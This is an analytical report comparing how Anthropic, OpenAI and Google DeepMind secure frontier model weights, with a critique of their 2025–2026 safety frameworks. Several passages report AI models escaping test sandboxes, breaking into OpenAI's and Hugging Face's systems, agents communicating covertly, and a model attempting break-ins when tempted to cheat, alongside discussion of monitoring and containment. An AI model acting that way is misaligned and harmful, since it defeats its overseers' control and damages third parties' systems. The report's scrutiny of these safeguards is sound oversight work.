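| Which attackers are in scope? | A list in the policy | No list in the policy; the February Risk Report describes the scope |
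| Which controls does it require? | Whatever achieves the target, under four criteria that include audit plans and partners' servers | Measures at least as robust as the existing ones |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, when they approve a Risk Report |
| What happens if it is not met? | Interim measures or, failing those, deletion of the weights; no training of equally capable models | Anthropic reports the change; it has no general duty to withdraw the model or delete the weights |

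Nuclear and radiological weapons are no longer part of the threshold, and a model that can do a junior researcher's job no longer requires ASL-3 security for that reason alone. Under a new check, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models already create the danger.

The last row shows the largest change, and the public may learn of a problem late. If Anthropic relaxes a control the day after a Risk Report's cutoff date, it can publish that report 30 days later and the next one six months after that, so the change might not become public for about seven months. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board but doesn't have to tell the public.

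Anthropic still commits to delay development in two situations, both involving models at the automated research threshold. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Weak ASL-3 security on a model below that threshold would not trigger either commitment.

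### Anthropic's reasons and the outside response

In a post with the same title as the policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic described ASL-3 as a success that it had been able to implement alone and at reasonable cost. It feared that the stronger protections it had sketched for later levels might be impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible". It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that persuading others to act was harder because tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold.

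Anthropic could have kept the old structure and written easy requirements for ASL-4 and ASL-5, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. That is fair, since openly withdrawing a promise is better than making it meaningless. But none of these reasons explains why Anthropic also removed the criteria and consequences for ASL-3, a standard it said it had already met. It could have kept them for current models and changed only the plans for later ones. The SL5 example also involves a higher level of security than the argument needs, since Anthropic's recommendations stop at roughly SL4.

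Most press coverage focused on the promise to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) reported that the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Changes to the protection of model weights received less attention, although under the old policy the main consequence of inadequate security was a duty to pause.

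The commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* approves of the policy's reference to SL4 and of protection against insiders up to the chief executive. But it gives Anthropic too much credit by treating insider protection as something the company's security must now provide. Anthropic recommends such protection for the industry at the automated research threshold, and its ASL-3 standard still does not cover threats from insiders with access.

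Anthropic does commit itself to publishing Risk Reports and protecting staff who report breaches, so the same commentary goes too far when it concludes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". The conclusion is nearly right about weight security, though. The commentary also credits Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, with a test: if Anthropic doesn't follow its own recommendations even while it leads the field, voluntary self-governance has largely failed. Anyone can apply this test once a model crosses one of the SL4 thresholds, provided Anthropic reports its security candidly.

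A companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing the change before breaking the old rules, but maintains that the company broke promises people had relied on. It describes Karnofsky as an advocate of the rewrite who now considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. This fits the doubts he had expressed about detailed policies during the cloud dispute.

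### Security incidents since the activation

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three cases in which a Claude model, during evaluations of its cybersecurity skills, had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to *Security*, a page that lists the company's posts on the subject. Claude exposed those systems, but its own weights were not exposed or stolen.

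The attackers listed in ASL-3 are people and organisations, so these cases fall outside the standard and are not evidence that a listed attacker could succeed. They are evidence against Anthropic's ability to contain its models, which is the purpose of weight security in the August Risk Report. But a test environment does not necessarily contain the weights, and a model that escapes onto the internet does not automatically gain access to where Anthropic stores them.

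Misuse of Claude is a separate matter. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that over the previous eight months it had found and disrupted operations in which people tried to use the model maliciously. They could do this through the ordinary service, without possessing the weights. Such cases test the Deployment Standard. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026), published that month, describes a product that also relates to this standard. It monitors for misuse automatically without retaining customers' data.

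### The delay before the next model

Anthropic may have reached one of its thresholds in November 2026. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news item, relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. If that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic's recommendations now call for roughly SL4, but a second-hand account is too weak a basis for assuming it was.

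Better evidence of a change came on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on slowing the pace of development. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Anthropic had also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that the extra time was partly to better protect model weights, and that Anthropic had raised the security standard it requires before such training begins.

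Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing some outside software with its own. Amodei said no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He also said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and considered this typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many gave a route to the weights. Some may have existed while Anthropic described its weights as highly protected, and a single serious flaw might contradict that description even though thousands of minor ones would not.

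The delay shows that Anthropic will still hold back a model for security reasons when its policy doesn't clearly require it to. Anthropic had made explicit in version 3.1 of the policy that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. Under the 2025 policy, a published standard determined when it had to stop and what it had to fix before continuing. To judge the new clusters in the same way, outsiders would need to know which attackers the clusters should withstand.

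## OpenAI's security claims for High and Critical models

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also promises stronger security for more capable models, but its policies do not list the attackers that this security should withstand. The main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a policy it first published in December 2023. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing danger, such as terrorists making a known biological weapon, and Critical capability if it creates a danger with no real precedent. OpenAI has treated several models as High since July 2025, and in September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it designated as Critical.

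### One standard for every High model

The framework covers three areas. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. This is close to the threshold for Anthropic's ASL-3 standard. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that now limit attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

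| Area | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against the model's own harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Required | Required before outside release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for outside release | Required for large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

OpenAI also requires security controls earlier than other safeguards, while it is still developing a High model. Safeguards against misuse can wait until launch. This is the right order, because the model can be stolen before launch.

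The High security standard is an appendix of less than two pages. Among other things, OpenAI requires:

- threat models that cover attackers inside and outside the company
- several overlapping defences, including physical security, separate networks and encryption
- access only for people whose work needs it, with multi-factor authentication and regular reviews
- approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure
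- staff on call at all hours to respond to incidents
- regular checks by outside auditors, with a public summary of the findings

This is stricter on audits than ASL-3 was in May 2025, when Anthropic only had to develop plans for them. Other items give OpenAI more discretion. Access to a High model "may require additional approvals", so the company could meet the standard without the two-person approval that was central to Anthropic's controls. The list does not mention model weights. Most of it, like the general standards OpenAI cites, such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, would suit a bank or a hospital equally well.

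OpenAI writes that its practices are "designed to protect against external and internal adversaries", which excludes no one. Anthropic's scope was narrower, but it set a target of stopping most of the attackers it listed. OpenAI sets no such target and does not place itself on RAND's scale. An engineer who sells a copy of the weights would be an internal adversary under OpenAI's wording, although such an engineer had been out of scope at Anthropic since 14 May 2025. Even so, the theft would not prove that OpenAI had missed its standard, because every practice on its list could have been in place at the time.

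It is slightly unclear whether the listed practices are binding. OpenAI says it "will require" them for High models, but it introduces the whole appendix as a set of illustrative examples. The "will require" sentence is more specific, so it probably takes precedence.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had raised the early complaint about Anthropic's cloud providers, analysed the framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* for AI Lab Watch, his project on developers' safety practices. He found it impossible to evaluate OpenAI's level of security from principles of this kind, and he thought the policy lacked accountability. He is right that outsiders can't judge how strong the security is, since each practice on the list can be strict or lax. But they could notice if some controls were missing, for example if OpenAI never published a summary of its audits. OpenAI appears not to have answered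 him publicly.

### Who judges, and when development must stop

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards for a model are sufficient. Senior management appoints its members, who are OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, to renewable one-year terms. The group works from a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards and security controls against it and estimates the remaining risk. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.

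The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Anthropic's board had no comparable vote on whether the ASL-3 safeguards were sufficient.

OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

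OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model if its safeguards are insufficient. Unlike Anthropic's policy at the time, OpenAI's framework does not require the company to delete the weights or move them to isolated storage. OpenAI could therefore hold back a High model because of weak security but leave it on the same poorly secured servers.

For a Critical model, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 it had not worked out those safeguards. For all three areas, it wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Stein-Perlman listed this among the gaps in the policy. OpenAI said it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

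The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified the Critical standard. To continue, OpenAI must also meet a separate requirement that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risks during development. But OpenAI does not promise to publish the standard or show it to anyone outside the company, so the public might not learn when the halt ended or what ended it.

### From ChatGPT agent to GPT-5.3-Codex

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High in biology as a precaution. It did the same with GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written for regulators, explains that when the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as over the line even without direct evidence. Anthropic took the same kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's policy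 also ties security to a model's classification, so a model the company treats as High needs High security.

OpenAI had started to prepare in June 2025, as it recalled a year later in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). That document lists stronger safeguards, more testing, work with outside experts and "additional security controls", but does not describe those controls. Outsiders can probe the safeguards against misuse, because anyone with an account can try to get a forbidden answer about a pathogen and publish the result. They cannot legally test the security of the model weights without OpenAI's permission. Treating ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High implied that the listed security practices were in place, but readers had to take OpenAI's word for how well they worked.

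GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, followed in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it drew a complaint that the company had broken California law. The new designation triggered the rule about the model's own actions inside OpenAI but did not change the security standard.

This is in tension with a warning in OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI wrote that a model that is High in cybersecurity and can also act alone for long periods might get past monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running software). OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. A model that can attack the company's defences would seem to need stronger security than a model that gives good answers about biology. The required safeguards against harmful actions by the model address some of this risk, but they don't stop a criminal from using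 a stolen copy to break into other companies.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) later gave a fairly full account of how the company had improved its cyber safeguards after February. It described training models to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to look for misuse, and investigating suspicious activity afterward. OpenAI said it strengthened these safeguards with each launch, but it gave no similar history of how it protected the weights over the same period.

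### The description of weight protection in May 2026

OpenAI had published more about the weights on 28 May 2026, when it released the Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the document shows how its practices fit emerging legal requirements in California and the European Union, and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its own approach.

OpenAI says it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit. Access requires multi-factor authentication and approval from more than one person, and the system keeps detailed logs. OpenAI limits how fast authorised staff can use the interfaces that reach model parameters. It screens and trains its employees and contractors, monitors for unusual activity, and runs models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. Outside assessments include SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification.

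This fills some of the gaps left in 2025. OpenAI now explicitly includes approval by more than one person among its protections for the weights, and it counts contractors as possible insiders, one of the points Habryka and Karnofsky disputed over Anthropic's policy. It is less clear whether OpenAI would count the staff of a company that owns the building. The protection covers "unreleased" weights, which presumably means any weights OpenAI has not made public, including those of a model that customers already use through its servers.

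The document still names no attackers and gives no audit findings, and it describes a single security programme for all the models it covers. In it, OpenAI sorts cyber capabilities into three tiers and defines Tier 3 in almost the same words as the Critical threshold, but does not require stronger protection of the weights at Tier 3 than at Tier 2. Neither framework states how much better OpenAI would protect a Critical model than a High one.

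### The new requirements of August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

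OpenAI said it was introducing stricter security controls for its more capable models. These controls included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, better monitoring and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) mentioned the weight protections in its summary and noted that the company still called its assessment of the model preliminary.

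The announcement's phrase about weights is so short that it is hard to tell what changed. OpenAI had said ten weeks earlier that it already encrypted weights in storage and in transit. The improvement might have been encrypting them while the model is running, or giving fewer people access to them.

More detail came on 18 August in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then OpenAI was also responding to an incident in July, when its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It described three changes to the systems on which it trains and tests its models:

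- **Workload isolation:** programs that run code written by a model, or other untrusted code, need stronger sandboxes.
- **Network isolation:** a break-in at one point should not by itself open the way to the internet or to other internal networks.
- **Continuous security testing:** OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights, and began investing in automated attacks on its own defences.

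It applied the strictest level to all work on Astra and to other cyber-related work. Several pauses overlapped during these weeks, and only one was specifically about Astra's failure to meet the new standard.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused them right after the July incident, then reviewed them one by one |
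| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models meant for release | Paused it for two weeks |
| Astra work that did not meet the new requirements | Paused it from 7 August; a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back until 28 August |

These pauses are better evidence that OpenAI prioritizes security than a statement saying so. OpenAI wrote that the work had brought great cost and delays to its research. It also estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A company is unlikely to accept this just for appearances. However, most of the requirements OpenAI explained were about containing a model, and it did not discuss theft of weights in its 18 August post.

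Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, as saying that the new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see". The article described the bigger test as whether the next version of the framework would turn emergency measures into permanent requirements.

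That test was still unresolved weeks later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for structured safety documents before any leading training run continues, and said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

### The claim of sufficiency for Astra

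On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In tests led by experts, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI also said that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", the condition its framework sets. It released the model two days later, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

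"Path to Astra" gives reasons for the claim, but they cover only two dangers, malicious people using Astra through OpenAI's service and the model itself taking unauthorised action. OpenAI published test results for both. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to obtain forbidden cyber help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In a simulated test with tempting ways to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were not blocking it, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, but outsiders can at least argue about what they measure.

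This account omits theft of the weights. That is a serious gap, because a thief is also a malicious user and could escape or remove most of the safeguards OpenAI describes. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on the restrictions for ordinary customers, which wouldn't bind a thief either. So the claim that the risk is sufficiently small depends on the unstated premise that nobody steals the model.

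OpenAI may have examined that premise carefully in private. Under its framework, the Safeguards Report should cover security controls, and the company had announced better protection for weights on 7 August. It may also have left the subject out to avoid helping attackers. But it could have named the kinds of attacker it had prepared for without revealing any defence, as Anthropic did in 2025.

Which attackers the security is meant to stop matters more for Astra than it did for the models treated as High in biology. Anthropic left targeted state programmes out of ASL-3 on the grounds that they had little to gain from the model. That reason is much weaker for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems on its own. A state's hackers have obvious uses for such a model, and they are among the people best able to steal it. The public has reason to know if OpenAI's security is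 meant to stop only criminals. A claim to stop states as well would be a claim to have done something that RAND's experts considered very difficult.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on halting development. It paused much of its work on Astra in August but continued some training and tests that met the new requirements. OpenAI could respond that it did not designate the model as Critical until 1 September, and that by then it had specified stronger standards. Its practice with High models weakens the argument about timing, because it treated those models as over the threshold once it could not rule this out. The argument about standards is better, because OpenAI did set out what its safeguards against misuse and unauthorised actions must achieve at Critical, and it had defined security requirements for its research systems. But it has published nothing comparable for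 the model's weights.

OpenAI wrote in its framework in April 2025 that it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical while the revision was apparently unfinished. This was probably not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise. But it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could compare the controls for its first Critical model with a standard written beforehand, and allowing that comparison is one of the main reasons to publish such a framework.

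### What the agent incidents show about theft

In July 2026, several OpenAI models, not including Astra, got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal tests of their cyber skills. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, they compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

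The incident was not weight theft. The agents started inside OpenAI's systems, where the company had put them, whereas a foreign hacker would first have to get in. Access to part of a research network is not the same as access to the place where the weights are stored, or to the keys that decrypt them. Stealing the weights would also mean moving a file that may run to terabytes, far more data than an agent may need to send to break into another company's system.

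The incident is still relevant to OpenAI's security claims. In May, the company had told regulators and the public that it ran models in sandboxes with outgoing connections restricted by default. Less than two months later, models got out of such a sandbox. This does not prove the statement false, since a restriction can exist and still fail. But it is one of the few times outsiders could compare OpenAI's description of a control with how that control performed against a capable adversary.

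The repairs suggest that the research systems had weaknesses of the kind human intruders look for. OpenAI removed shared services that might have been vulnerable, cut back permanent access rights and worked on collecting better security logs. Intruders typically enter through a weak point, use excess privileges to move further in, and benefit if nobody is reading the logs. It would be surprising if all of these problems had been confined to machines far from any model weights, though the public evidence does not show where they were.

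Before the incident, OpenAI had not monitored every training and evaluation run that used tools. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At 100 megabits a second, an hour is enough to send out 45 gigabytes, or 4.5% of a one-terabyte file, so a response that fast would stop most bulk thefts over a network. But the system monitors what models do, and OpenAI has not said how quickly it would notice an employee or an intruder who copied the weights by other means.

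A model with strong cyber skills also makes it harder to separate containment from protection against thieves. An outsider might trick an agent that already works inside the company, or a dishonest employee might direct one. The thief would then have the agent's skills and its position behind the outer defences. The Preparedness Framework mentions that an adversary could subvert a model. Better isolation of agents would help against this, which is the strongest reason to count the August changes as an improvement in weight security, though OpenAI did not present them that way.

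OpenAI said in "Path to Astra" that, according to tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident, the safeguards on its public service at the time would have prevented it. That may well be true, and it is useful for customers to know. But the break-in happened in a research environment, and RAND says that research environments are among the places where weights need protection.

The TechRadar article, written by a threat hunting manager at the security company Forescout, argues that the incidents should not be seen solely as a failure of AI, and that instructions and safety rules cannot make up for weaknesses in the infrastructure around a model. An employee of a security vendor has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but OpenAI's repairs are consistent with it.

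More incidents have happened since, or at least more have become known. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face case as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". This is an allegation in a lawsuit, and the total does not show how many of the cases came near the weights. If even a few did, outsiders would learn more about OpenAI's security from them than from any certificate.

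### Offline training and the reviews that followed

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that OpenAI paused frontier training again in September and resumed it on 1 October without internet access. Agents in training now use stored copies of web pages instead of live sites. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it has not said what safeguards would be sufficient.

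This could be the year's most useful change for weight security. If a training cluster has no route to the internet, a remote thief cannot send the weights directly out of it. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to isolate its weights in a similar way. However, the benefit is limited to training and most tests, because OpenAI has to copy a finished model to systems that must be online to serve customers.

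The isolation is also imperfect. OpenAI's own test agents found ways to escape the virtual machines meant to hold them, and a way to communicate with one another. The company said it had disclosed and fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and improved its monitoring. Finding such flaws in tests is much better than finding them through an attack, but the strengthened environment still had serious gaps when the tests began.

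OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that every model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the board's committee may oversee them. Under this wording, some reviews might never reach the group. OpenAI also says the Hugging Face incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

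The number of models worth stealing has grown. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. Vetting customers limits who may use the model but does not protect it from theft. Because GPT-6 Cyber is built for authorised attacks, it presumably refuses fewer requests than Astra, so a thief would have fewer safeguards to remove.

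OpenAI has been more open about adversarial distillation, another way to copy a model's abilities, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers. In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI warns that the copy may have dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. It reports that in an internal test, attackers' average success in extracting the model's hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% with the original GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. The warning applies even more strongly to stolen weights, because the thief gets the model itself. OpenAI could not publish a success rate for real thefts, but it could report in general terms how a team of hired attackers fared when it tried to reach the weights.

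According to ITPro, OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to internal resources such as source code, monitoring systems and saved versions of its models. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during the largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. ITPro does not list protecting model weights against theft as a subject for any of the four.

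## Google DeepMind's security levels and xAI's claim

Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's Gemini models, uses the RAND scale that OpenAI leaves out of its policy. In its Frontier Safety Framework, it names a security level for each of the most dangerous capabilities it tests for. In August 2025, it wrote that its security already matched the level a new model might need. It made this claim in one sentence and gave no evidence for it.

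### Capabilities and their security levels

Google DeepMind builds its safety framework around critical capability levels (CCLs). A CCL is the minimum capability a model needs to open a path to severe harm if nobody takes precautions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) pair the same five CCLs with security levels.

| What the model can do | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
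|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | SL3 |
| Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 | SL4 |

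Google uses RAND's goals for each security level but not RAND's list of measures, so readers learn roughly which attackers the security should stop but little about the controls.

Google gives a reason for each level. It expects that the people a model would help most with a CBRN weapon are unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning has the same gap as Anthropic's case for excluding states, because a skilled thief can pass the weights to people who do need the help. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. That argument holds only if defenders can fix flaws faster than the thief can exploit them.

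### Changes since February 2025

The first version of the framework dates from May 2024. Google added the security levels in version 2.0, on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced them as "recommendations" that would help identify where the strongest efforts to prevent theft were needed.

In version 3.0, Google rewrote the definitions of the capabilities that trigger the levels and removed two figures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) quotes the older definitions. A model reached one of the cyber CCLs if it cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. For AI research, Google gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. The new definitions refer instead to "severe scale" and "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) explained that it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats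 that warrant the strictest treatment. Severe harm is arguably a better measure of danger than a cost ratio, but the change makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a security level is due.

Version 3.1 brought the main change to security itself. Google created a level between RAND's SL2 and SL3. SL2+ starts from SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google's examples include:

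- teams dedicated to insider risk, and background checks for staff with sensitive access
- checks for tampering with training data
- simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries
- active searches for intruders, with staff ready to respond at all hours

SL2+ has a wider scope than Anthropic's ASL-3 because Google does not exclude insiders who can reach the weights. It covers much the same attackers as RAND's SL3, but Google says only that the measures "address risks" from them, without saying how many attempts the measures should stop. Google lists measures to prevent "unilateral access" among its examples for SL3 but not for SL2+, so under SL2+ one engineer might still be able to copy the weights without a second person's approval.

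Google's added protection against well-resourced groups is welcome, but its published rationale for the CBRN level hardly changed. That rationale was a reason to stop at SL2, and it does not explain why Google then went further.

### How binding the levels are

The levels are still recommendations. Google describes each as the minimum that the whole field should apply to a model with that capability, and believes they will be "of limited social utility" unless every frontier developer adopts them. It emphasises that the whole field must adopt the SL4 requirement. Google may also adjust a level, for example if a model is only slightly more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

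frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, describes the update as one in which Google "commits to a higher security standard" for misuse risks. This overstates it. When a model reaches a CCL, Google can accept the risk of continuing to develop or deploy it if the weights have the recommended security, or if Google "otherwise" judges its security adequate. One ground for that judgment is that the security matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. Suppose Google and a rival both have models at the cyber CCL and both have weak security. Google could call its own security adequate because it matches the rival's, and a rival with the same rule could reason in the same way.

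This argument has some merit. If an equally dangerous model is less well protected elsewhere, a thief can steal that one instead, and Google would pay for stricter security without making the public much safer. But each developer that relies on this argument makes it easier for the next one to do so.

Version 3.1 is slightly firmer in one respect, because it drops the words "for example", which introduced Google's conditions for accepting the risk in version 3.0. The security condition also applies to further development, whereas safeguards against misuse are required only for external release. However, Google commits to a full assessment of dangerous capabilities only before a new model's first external deployment. It may run earlier checks, but the weights could exist for some time before Google decides which security level they need.

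Google's written commitments are also weaker on security than on misuse. For a model at a CCL, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment safeguards have made the risk acceptable. For weight security, Google says only that its infrastructure undergoes penetration tests and other assessments and that it keeps improving the infrastructure in response. It describes internal legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the people who decide whether the security level is adequate. Google implies that a model with inadequate security should not go forward, but it doesn't say what it would then do with the weights.

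### What an early-warning alert triggers

Google sets an alert threshold somewhat below each CCL so that a model does not cross the CCL unnoticed between assessments. When a model reaches this threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL, analyses the risk with internal and, where needed, external experts, and prepares a response plan. Most plans centre on the framework's safeguards, but reaching the threshold does not automatically trigger the recommended security level.

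If the model is far from the CCL and Google considers the risk acceptable, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This can be sensible, because an alert that every new model triggers provides little information. It also means that Google may respond to a crossed threshold by changing it, without strengthening security.

The framework's rules for accepting risk cover models that have reached the CCL and models that have not. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a harder case, in which Google cannot tell whether a model has reached the CCL. Google then designates the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and mitigates accordingly. This resembles Anthropic's precautionary rule of May 2025, but Google does not specify in the report whether the recommended security level must be in place.

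### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

The question first became practical on 1 August 2025, when Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Eight internal and seven external experts had worked through scenarios in which someone with few resources attempts a CBRN attack. They estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web search with some stages. Outside testers also found errors and inconsistencies that only an expert would notice. Google concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold and that it could not rule out the CCL without further study.

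Google DeepMind's framework recommends SL2 for this CCL. The company wrote that its security measures "have already been aligned with RAND SL2", and described this level as "required" under the framework, although the framework's levels are only recommendations. The word "already" suggests that Google thought it needed no new security work for the launch.

Google offered nothing to support the sentence. It listed no controls, named no auditor and gave no test results. It described its safeguards against misuse in much more detail, including monitoring, account closures and testers' attempts to get around the protections. Google also prepared a safety case based on those safeguards, and its internal Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed the case before launch. Like OpenAI's argument for Astra, the safety case depends on nobody stealing the model.

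Anthropic had been in a very similar position with Claude Opus 4 ten weeks earlier, but its standard covered organised criminals and corporate spies. Google claimed only a level aimed at opportunistic hackers, though its actual security may have been as strong as Anthropic's or stronger.

### Gemini 3 Pro

In November 2025 Google DeepMind reported that further analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the CBRN level after all. It did not publish the analysis. If the finding is right, the framework did not call for SL2 for that model.

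Gemini 3 Pro, the subject of the November report, reached none of the CCLs. It came closest in cyber, where it solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 challenges that were more realistic and simulated complete attacks, and it solved none of them from start to finish. The framework recommended SL2 for models that reached the cyber CCL, so the recommendation did not apply to Gemini 3 Pro.

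Google did not claim a RAND level for Gemini 3 Pro. It said it was committed to "the highest standards of security" and had robust measures to protect the model's parameters from theft. The measures it listed, such as access management, physical security and rewards for reporting flaws, would suit almost any large technology company. Google mentioned a "multi-tiered system" that matches security to risk, but did not say which tier applied to this model. It could easily have mentioned SL2, since it had claimed that level three months earlier and presumably had not lowered its security.

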